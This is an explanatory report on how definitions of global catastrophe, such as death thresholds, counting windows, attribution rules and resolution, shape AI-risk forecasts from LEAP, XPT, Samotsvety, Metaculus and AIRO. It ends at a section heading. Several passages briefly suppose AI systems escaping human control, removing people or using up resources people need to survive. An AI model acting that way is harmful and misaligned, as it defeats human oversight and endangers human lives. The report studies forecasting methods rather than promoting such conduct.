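# How definitions of global catastrophe shape AI risk forecasts and how they resolve

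## What a catastrophe question asks and how it is settled

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability that AI will cause harm of a stated size by a stated date. Researchers collect these forecasts from AI specialists, superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy on short-range questions), the general public and, recently, AI models. The forecasts differ enormously, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because the word "catastrophe" has no agreed meaning.

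Two expert panels whose results appeared in 2026 gave especially different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel gave a probability of at least 10% to a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030.

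These results are compatible because the two studies define catastrophe differently and report different statistics. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 830 million people. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Any event that meets LEAP's definition also meets the Delphi study's, but a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet only the Delphi study's. LEAP reports the median of its experts' answers, while the Delphi study reports the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up.

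Even within a single panel, forecasts can change greatly with the definition of the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts gave a 2% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and a 62% chance to a much smaller AI-driven event by the same date, one causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### The parts of a question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, found that many expert predictions were too vague for anyone to mark right or wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes his remedy as tying the forecast to an objective measure, then setting a deadline and waiting. A question about catastrophe needs a few more parts than that:

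- The event: the kind of occurrence that counts, such as a pandemic, a war or any mass death whatever its source.
- The threshold: the level of harm the event must reach, such as the death of 10% of humanity.
- The counting window: the period within which the deaths must fall, such as any five years.
- The deadline: the date by which the event must have happened, such as the end of 2050.
- The attribution rule: the test by which the question decides whether AI caused the deaths.
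- The source: the statistics or reports that will supply the facts.
- The judge: the person, panel or organisation that reads the source and gives the verdict.

The counting window and the deadline are easy to confuse. A question might ask whether 10% of humanity will die within some five-year period before 2100. A famine that killed 10% over twenty years would not count, even if all the deaths came before 2100.

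*Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), which a user submitted to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting site, shows what happens when parts of a question are missing. It has a ten-year deadline and a rough threshold of "millions", but its description is just a link to a CNN article. Two million deaths would presumably count, but it is unclear whether they could be spread over the whole decade, or whether AI "causes" a war if commanders relied on an AI system's faulty warning. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything that will happen in the next ten years and still give different probabilities. The only commenter who tried to improve the question proposed a different one, about what share of human-caused catastrophes AI regulations would be designed to prevent.

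Writing out these parts takes a lot of work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and argued about them. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that the team spent probably six months on definitions (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). They had found that earlier literature on AI risk used definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Forecasts based on such different definitions could not be compared, and Karger argued that people who start from different definitions cannot even disagree properly. The team therefore gave participants something like three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant.

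### Resolution and annulment

Resolution is the decision, after the fact, that a question came out yes or no. It follows the question's written criteria, which can differ from what most people would say had happened. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A newspaper reader might well have called that a government restricting AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it did not count, because both models had already been released. This case was easy to resolve because the directive was public, its date was known and no one had died.

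Some questions need a judge because no statistic can settle them. In the XPT, forecasters predicted when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers. Since authors may hide how much help they had, the criteria provided for a panel to decide. A question about AI-caused deaths also needs a judge, because death registers record that people died, and sometimes of what, but not what part software played.

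Annulment cancels a question because its outcome cannot be decided fairly, for instance when the criteria turn out to be ambiguous or the source stops publishing. The question then drops out of everyone's score. This affects what a forecast means, because a forecaster who wants a good score should estimate the chance of a "yes" among the cases that will be settled at all. Write p for the chance that the catastrophe happens and a for the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, leads to annulment, and suppose that the question always settles cleanly if nothing happens. The chance of "yes", given that there is a verdict, is then

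p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)].

If p is 5% and a is 50%, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% would be right to enter about 2.6%.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to resolve the question or collect a prize, so a very low forecast can never be penalised. Harford drily calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" in this case. Even for lesser disasters, the wait is long. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

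### Definitions in use

Writers in this literature often switch between three terms that mean different things. A global catastrophe is an event that does very serious harm across much of the world, though *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the term has no single precise definition. Extinction is the end of the human species or, in forecasting practice, a fall in its population below some very small number. An existential catastrophe is an event about as bad as humanity's premature extinction, whether or not anyone dies in it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives permanent global totalitarian rule as an example.

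Some authors define global catastrophe without a number. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale". That definition can set the scope of a report, but it is too vague to resolve a forecasting question. Others set a numerical threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, counts 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a threshold of about 1 million deaths when it estimated the chances of various calamities. For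 the XPT, Hadshar gives thresholds of 10% of humanity dying for catastrophe and 5,000 survivors for extinction.

Legislators have set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", and the governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

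| Definition | Harm that counts | Deaths needed at today's population | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion in losses | 10 million, or none | None |
| Metaculus Ragnarök series (2018) | World population falls by at least 10% in five years or less | 830 million more than births | An AI "failure-mode" |
| XPT catastrophe (2022) | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 830 million | Deaths because of AI |
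| XPT extinction (2022) | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Nearly 8.3 billion | Extinction because of AI |
| Samotsvety (2024) | About 1 million deaths | 1 million | Separate forecasts by cause |
| Delphi study (2025 survey) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | 1 million, or none | Belongs to one of 24 AI risks |
| LEAP catastrophe (2026) | Of the people alive when a five-year period begins, more than 10% are dead when it ends | 830 million | Directly caused by AI |
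| LEAP smaller event (2026) | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 50, or none | An AI-driven event |
| AIRO catastrophe (2026) | An event kills at least 10% of humanity | 830 million | AI as proximate cause |
| California SB 53 (as signed, 2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 51, or none | The model materially contributes, through listed kinds of conduct |
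| New York RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | 100, or none | The model causes or materially enables the harm |

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in September 2026. A proximate cause is one close enough to the outcome to be considered responsible for it.

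Several of these definitions can also be met by financial damage alone, but they differ widely in how much damage they treat as equivalent to one death. Dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death in the Delphi study, $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković and $2 billion for LEAP's smaller event. AIRO's separate forecasts of cumulative harm from AI incidents use steps such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which comes to $2.2 million per death. When the amount per death is low, as in the Delphi study, the financial threshold is by far the easier one to reach. For LEAP's smaller event, the death threshold is easier to reach, since one airliner crash blamed on AI could be enough.

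The Delphi rubric has other weaknesses. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind it, told experts to use the highest severity level that any type of harm reached, so a risk could be rated catastrophic for surveillance or lost trust alone. In the paper's summary of the scale, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, which leaves a $50 billion loss without a level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. For example, authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% mark. Their figures are more useful for ranking experts' concerns than for estimating the probability of any specific event.

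Even extinction can be defined in different ways. Metaculus lists a question in the Ragnarök series on whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. That would leave up to 415 million people alive, more than now live in the United States, whereas the XPT's threshold would leave fewer people than live in a small town.

### Where the 10% line came from

The 10% threshold most common in AI forecasting is older than the AI panels. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, set the threshold at the death of roughly a tenth of the world's population, or something of comparable impact. The Metaculus series, which began in October 2018, used a 10% fall in population and added a limit of five years. The XPT kept both numbers in 2022 but counted deaths instead of the fall in population. LEAP and AIRO, which come from the institute that ran the XPT,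 kept the 10%. The threshold has therefore most likely persisted because later projects inherited it from earlier ones. Keeping it allows readers to compare a 2026 forecast with one from 2022, as long as the rest of the wording matches.

Arguments for 10%, as against 5% or 20%, are harder to find. In the interview, Karger argues for a precise threshold, but any exact number would meet that requirement. The 10% threshold still has some clear advantages. It represents the same share of humanity as the population grows, unlike a fixed death toll. It is too high for an ordinary war or epidemic to reach. It also leaves nine-tenths of humanity alive, so there might still be people able to count the dead.

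The 10% line also has drawbacks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters, in their written rationales for LEAP, expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before deaths could reach 10%. A low probability from such a forecaster reflects confidence in governments, and the forecaster may still expect AI to kill a great many people first. Harford points out that people can also observe smaller losses and perhaps learn something from them about the larger risks.

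### The population figures

Applying a percentage threshold requires a population figure, and working out how many deaths a catastrophe caused requires an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. The United Nations' 2024 projections put world population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion, with about 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year. Samotsvety equates 1 million deaths with 0.0118% of the population expected in 2029, which implies about 8.5 billion people and is consistent with the UN projections.

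Ten per cent of humanity is about 830 million people, about as many people as now die in thirteen years. Over any five years without a catastrophe, about 315 million people die, close to 4% of the population, and about 660 million are born.

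## How the required death toll changes the forecast

Raising the death toll a catastrophe question requires can only lower its probability, because any event that kills a billion people also kills a thousand. The size of the drop is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from panels that answered questions about two levels of harm in the same survey, because comparisons between panels mix the effect of the threshold with differences in who answered.

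### Exceedance probability

The exceedance probability of a death toll is the chance that an event's toll is at least that large. Insurers plot exceedance probability against the size of losses from floods and earthquakes. The curve starts high for small losses and never rises as losses grow. The threshold in a forecasting question corresponds to one point on such a curve.

*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction before 2032 that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and 25% to one that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Together, these forecasts imply a 55% chance that the worst malfunction meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

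Some of the forecasts in the post are inconsistent with each other. On Manifold, a prediction market where most betting uses play money, traders gave 55% to an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% to one that kills at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each market, so perhaps nobody had bothered to correct the mistake.

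### Comparisons within one panel

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts' forecasts for 2050 were 62% for the smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion) and 2% for the death of 10% of humanity. The second forecast is 31 times lower, while its death threshold is nearly 17 million times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave the smaller event 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

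Experts in the same survey also forecast the larger catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one.

The XPT, an older tournament, allows a similar comparison at higher death tolls. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. Because forecasts for distant deadlines such as 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will answer. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction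 by then. The medians among the roughly 30 AI experts were 12% and 3%. Raising the required death toll from a tenth of humanity to almost all of it thus divided the forecast by 5.6 among superforecasters and by 4 among AI experts.

Participants' written arguments help to explain the gap. Some thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. This is a reason to lower the forecast for extinction, but it barely affects the forecast for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. Others described AI systems that use up resources people need to survive, or that cool the planet until nobody can live on it. Either might kill nearly everyone if it happened at all, which would bring the two probabilities closer together.

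The gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts also depends on the deadline. Superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, 100 times the 0.0001% they gave for extinction. For 2050, the ratio was 24. Forecasters may have thought that only AI far more capable than 2022's could exterminate humanity, and that such AI was unlikely to exist by 2030.

Changing the required death toll can change which of two dangers forecasters consider more likely. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing 10% of humanity by 2100, almost twice the 2.13% they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38% versus 0.074%.

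The XPT also had a lower threshold for disease, which was a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, now about 83 million people, within five years. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that teams most often put the historical frequency of such epidemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this would imply a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, apparently because participants thought that medicine and public health had reduced the danger from natural pathogens. At the 10% threshold, superforecasters put the chance for natural pathogens at only 1%. Raising the required toll tenfold therefore cut the chance by a factor of at most about 24. The comparison is imperfect because the 10% question was in a separate survey, where participants gave numbers without reasons. The organisers moved it there because they feared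 that open discussion of the deadliest pathogens might spread dangerous ideas.

### Tail exponents

For several kinds of disaster, the upper part of the exceedance curve roughly follows a power law:

P(toll above x) ∝ x^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent. A death toll ten times larger is 10^a times less likely. With an exponent of 1, a disaster that kills 10 million people is a tenth as likely as one that kills 1 million, and with an exponent of 0.3 it is half as likely. When the exponent is low, the worst disasters are therefore not much rarer than moderate ones.

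Two forecasts from one panel are enough to calculate an exponent. Large probabilities need a conversion first, because a probability cannot exceed 100% however many events a forecaster expects. If events occur independently, a probability p of at least one event corresponds to an expected number of events λ = −ln(1 − p). LEAP's 62% becomes 0.97 expected events and its 2% becomes 0.020. The exponent is then

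a = ln(0.97 / 0.020) / ln(830 million / 50) ≈ 3.87 / 16.6 ≈ 0.23.

On this curve, lowering the required death toll a thousandfold, for example from 830 million to 830,000, makes the probability five times higher. The 2050 forecast is higher by about the same factor under LEAP's rapid-progress scenario than under its slow one.

The XPT's two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the expected numbers of events. The table lists this exponent for each danger in Hadshar's list, with deadlines in 2100.

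| Danger and panel | 10% of humanity dies | Extinction | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 0.6 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.7 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.9 |
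| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 2.7 |

AI has the lowest exponents in the table. Superforecasters thought a nuclear war or pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would very probably leave many survivors, but they were much less sure of this for an AI catastrophe.

Researchers have also fitted exponents to past disasters. Aaron Clauset's work on wars between states since 1823 gives an exponent of about 0.5 for battle deaths. (His papers report about 1.5 because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one.) Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied major epidemics over some 2,500 years and found an exponent below 1. An exponent below 1 makes the average toll in the fitted model infinite, though the real toll cannot exceed the world's population, as Cirillo and Taleb stress. In practice, a few of the largest events account for most of the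 deaths.

The XPT's exponents for AI are close to those for historical wars, but this is only weak evidence that they are right. Nuclear war is the danger in the table that most resembles Clauset's data, yet the superforecasters' exponent for it is more than three times his. Historical fits also provide little evidence about the last step to extinction, because no recorded war or epidemic has come near it.

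LEAP's exponent is well below those from past disasters. If AI disasters followed a curve with an exponent of 0.5 from 50 deaths upwards, a 62% chance of the smaller event would imply only about a 0.02% chance that AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050. The experts' 2% forecast is more than 80 times higher. They evidently distinguished the larger catastrophe from an unusually severe software accident, and most seem to have had different mechanisms in mind for it. If they did, the next part of the curve would look different.

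### Limits of a single curve

Economic damage alone can meet many of these thresholds. LEAP respondents most often expected the smaller event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could cost $100 billion without killing 50 people. At AIRO's exchange rate of $2.2 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. If respondents were mainly thinking of an event of that size, LEAP's exponent rises from 0.23 to 0.39.

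The Metaculus malfunction questions are affected even more. Between the lower and the higher question, the death threshold rises tenfold and the damage threshold 200-fold. The drop from 80% to 25% implies an exponent of 0.75 if severity is measured in deaths, or 0.32 if it is measured in dollars. It is unclear from the forecasts which measure the forecasters had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has the same difficulty at more thresholds. Each week, each AI model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Besides the 10% catastrophe, the models forecast human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents at several levels of severity. Illness and economic damage count towards each level, so the Institute warns that the results are not forecasts of deaths alone. The harm is also cumulative, so a thousand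 incidents with a hundred deaths each would reach the 100,000 level, whereas an exceedance curve for single events would put those incidents at its lower end.

A deeper problem is that AI disasters may fall into two groups with very different death tolls. An accident in a power grid or a hospital system might kill dozens or thousands. An AI system that escaped human control and acted to remove people might kill almost everyone. If both are possible and disasters of intermediate size are unlikely, the curve has a long flat stretch in the middle, and a single exponent misdescribes every part of it. Such a stretch would produce a low exponent like LEAP's. But the protective rules that some LEAP respondents expected after smaller disasters would make the largest ones rarer and the curve steeper.

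Metaculus forecasts fit the idea that AI catastrophes come in two sizes. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, the forecasters gave a median probability of 50% that an AI catastrophe that reduced the population by at least 10% would go on to reduce it by 95% or more. A quarter of them gave 15% or less, and another quarter gave 87.5% or more. The median implies an exponent of about 0.3 between the 10% and 95% thresholds, half the value from the XPT's AI experts.

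The number of deaths stops being a useful scale near extinction. The death tolls of a disaster that leaves 5% of humanity alive and one that leaves 5,000 people alive differ by only about 5%, but humanity's chances of recovery are vastly different. The post's Metaculus figures imply about a 6.6% chance this century that AI reduces the population by at least 95%, and the forecast on a separate question is about 2% for AI reducing it below 5,000. Fitting a power law to those two numbers would require an exponent of more than 20. The number of survivors would make a better horizontal axis at this end of the curve, although no forecasting project uses it throughout.

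### Comparisons between panels

Most readers see these forecasts one at a time, each from a different panel. The next table compares forecasts of nearly the same event, an AI catastrophe that kills about 10% of humanity.

| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts (2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
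| AIRO models (2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2100, the highest forecast is almost six times the lowest. The XPT superforecasters' forecasts fall by that factor only when the required death toll increases tenfold. For 2030, the highest forecast is 47 times the lowest. Both XPT groups considered extinction less likely than the death of 10% of humanity, but the AI experts' forecast for extinction (3%) was higher than the superforecasters' forecast for the death of 10% (2.13%).

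The forecasts' dates explain only part of the spread. AI has advanced enormously since 2022, yet LEAP's experts gave lower probabilities in 2026 than the XPT's AI experts had given in 2022. Recruitment probably matters too. The XPT sought experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions against treating its biorisk specialists as representative of their field. According to the tournament's report, 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority.

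AI models on the same panel also disagree. AIRO's figure is the median of four models, whose forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute justifies using AI models partly on the grounds that one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. ForecastBench can only score questions that have resolved, so it gives little direct evidence about forecasts for 2100. The models also search the web and may find the human panels' forecasts, so agreement between AIRO and those panels may not be independent confirmation.

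*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT did not bring specialists and generalists into agreement. Neither group changed its forecasts much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look harder for supporting evidence when they no longer expect events to prove them wrong.

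The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 participants. The median forecast for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. These two informed groups differed by a factor of about 170 even though they used the same definition. That factor overstates the difference between ordinary panels, because the participants were chosen for their disagreement about AI.

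Panels disagree much less about small disasters. On LEAP's smaller event, the three groups' forecasts ranged from 35% to 70%, a factor of two. This is partly arithmetic, since two forecasts of at least 35% cannot differ by more than a factor of three. It may also be because forecasters can reason from past industrial accidents and cyberattacks. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

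#### Samotsvety's million deaths

Samotsvety's forecast uses a death threshold between those in LEAP's two questions. In 2024, members of the group estimated the chance that AI would directly cause more than 1 million deaths in any one of the following ten years. Their six forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%, and reported an aggregate of about 10%. The median is 13% and the ordinary mean is 17%, so the choice of averaging method can change the headline figure by a factor of almost two.

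One of the forecasters put the chance of a million AI-caused deaths at 40% and showed the calculation. The forecaster gave artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance of a million deaths was 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. The estimate counts wars fought with AI as well as misuse and AI takeover. Samotsvety's rules allow an event to fall under several headings, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

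A rough interpolation between the two points on LEAP's curve gives about a 9% chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths by 2050. Samotsvety reached almost the same probability for a period that ends in 2034, which implies considerably more danger per year.

#### The Delphi study's catastrophes

The Delphi study's figures are the highest for a short deadline. For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and then averaged the points. The headline count of 18 risks above 10% is for a scenario in which organisations and governments add no further AI-specific protections. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also gives results for a scenario in which they take practical, cost-effective measures. In that scenario, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities,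 weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

Two of those five, inequality and power centralisation, need not kill anyone directly, so the list gives little idea of how likely the experts thought a million deaths were.

The 24 probabilities also cannot be added or multiplied to give a total, because the categories overlap heavily. A cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, built by a company racing its competitors, could belong to at least three of them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. With overlapping risks, the total is at least as high as the highest single risk and may be well above it, but the published averages do not determine how far above.

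#### Metaculus and a stricter test

Differences between panels can affect a forecast more than differences in definition, and Metaculus provides the clearest example. Its question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) stood at 35% in October 2025, with 413 forecasters. At an earlier date it stood at 33%, with a quarter of forecasters at 14% or below and a quarter at 52% or above. LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 a 10% chance. The Metaculus test is stricter, because births can offset deaths and keep the population from falling by 10%. If both panels held the same views, the Metaculus forecast would be lower than LEAP's, but it was 3.5 times as high.

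The other panels' forecasts fall in between or below. AIRO's models gave a 19% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and XPT superforecasters gave 9.05%. The Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose their questions, and people who choose a series about global catastrophe may be more pessimistic than average. They also have little to lose from a poor forecast about 2100.

Readers can estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by multiplying the probability of a global catastrophe by the probability that AI would be responsible if one occurred. Tamay's question about the second probability had a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2% from 368 forecasters in October 2024. Multiplying that median by the 35% median for a global catastrophe gives about 12%. *Probability of AI caused disaster* used 40% and 33% and got 13.2%, but Hadshar cites a Metaculus figure of 3.99% for the same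 kind of event. Opinion may have shifted between the dates, or the figures may combine forecasts differently. Multiplying medians is also unreliable, because the people who think a catastrophe is likely may also be those who would blame AI.

### Wording and response format

How people enter their answers can affect a forecast more than the threshold and the panel combined. As part of the XPT research, the organisers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, lower by a factor of 750,000. The odds version also gave different example probabilities, so either change might have produced the difference. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect was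 surprising.

Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% or 5% because those look like small numbers, although 1% is ten thousand times larger than one in a million. Showing people the odds of other rare events gives them a comparison, but may also pull their answers towards those examples. It isn't known whether either format captures what people really believe, or whether they had a definite belief before being asked.

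Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disputed whether experts and superforecasters would be as easily swayed. Superforecasters have practice with small probabilities, which should help. But the tournament's background material on AI listed earlier estimates, several of them exactly 5%, and participants may have stayed close to those. Ezra Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the results could be too high or too low.

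Wording affects specialists' forecasts too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts gave AI researchers different versions of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% for the version about future AI advances causing this outcome, and 10% for the version about human inability to control advanced AI causing it. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the second probability should have been no higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

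The Delphi study's format may have raised its numbers in another way. An expert with no clear opinion who spread 100 points evenly over five levels would give catastrophe 20%. Averaging counts such answers in full, whereas a median would limit their influence. The size of any such effect is unknown because the study had no second group that answered in another format.

### The effect of the threshold alone

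Only comparisons that keep the panel, deadline and response format the same can isolate the effect of the required death toll. The XPT's AI questions come closest. Both count deaths, and financial losses can't satisfy either one, although only the catastrophe question sets a five-year window for the deaths. Raising the required toll tenfold cut the median forecast for 2100 by a factor of 4 to 6.

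Even this estimate depends on which forecasters are included. Among the participants with the best reciprocal scores, the factor was about 21 for superforecasters and 12.5 for AI experts, but there were only five such experts. Leaving out just ten superforecasters also changes the group's median extinction forecast in the tournament. It falls from 0.38% to 0.225% when Hadshar includes only the 78 who answered the follow-up survey.

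LEAP's factor of 31 covers a much wider range, from 50 deaths to 830 million, and probably overstates the effect of deaths alone. The smaller event can also qualify through financial damage, and its link to AI seems looser, since it only has to be "AI-driven" while the larger catastrophe must be "directly caused" by AI. Both differences raise the 62% forecast for the smaller event. A question about 50 deaths directly caused by AI would presumably have received a lower forecast, making the factor smaller.

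We can use these estimates to calculate how much of the gap between LEAP and the Delphi study could come from their different death tolls. With an exponent of 0.23, lowering LEAP's threshold from 830 million deaths to the Delphi study's 1 million would raise its 2030 forecast from 0.3% to 1.4%. With an exponent of 0.5, as for wars, the forecast would be about 8%. With the XPT superforecasters' 0.75, it would be 37%, far above the Delphi study's 10% line. The difference in death tolls could therefore account for anywhere from a small part of the gap to more than all of it. Asking LEAP's experts directly about a million deaths by 2030 would narrow that range far more than another estimate of the exponent.

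## Which deaths count: all deaths, excess deaths or a fall in population

A threshold of 10% of humanity seems to require 830 million deaths. How many of those a disaster must actually add depends on how the question counts, and the main forecasting projects don't all count in the same way. Their wording allows at least three readings:

- All deaths: more than 10% of the people alive when the window opens are dead when it closes, whatever killed them.
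- Excess deaths: the disaster adds deaths equal to 10% of humanity to the number expected without it.
- Net fall: the population is at least 10% smaller when the window closes than when it opened, so births offset deaths.

### The wording of each question

LEAP's wording fits the all-deaths reading best. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than a tenth of the people "alive at the start of a five-year period" have died by its end. Taken literally, this includes a 90-year-old who dies of a stroke in a country the disaster never reached. But the institute also refers to a catastrophe "leading to the deaths" of more than 10% of the world's population, which suggests that only deaths caused by the catastrophe should count. Neither phrase mentions ordinary deaths, so a judge could defend either reading.

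Hadshar gives the XPT's AI question in short form as ">10% of humans die within 5 years", which doesn't specify the cause of death or whether babies born during the five years count. Counting those babies would have made a large difference when mortality was higher. According to UN figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), 238 million people died from 1950 to 1954, or 9.5% of the 1950 population, though nobody regards those years as a global catastrophe. Many of the dead must have been babies born after the period began, whom LEAP's wording would exclude.

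The XPT's full question on nuclear weapons was more precise. It asked whether the weapons would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive when the period began, so ordinary deaths could not count. The AI question likewise required deaths because of AI, so it is close to the excess-deaths reading. AIRO's definition, an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, is also close to that reading because it excludes people who die of unrelated causes, such as strokes.

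Metaculus asks whether the human population will "decrease by at least 10% during any period of 5 years". The question's title doesn't mention deaths, so it can only refer to a net fall in population.

### The calculation for 2026 to 2030

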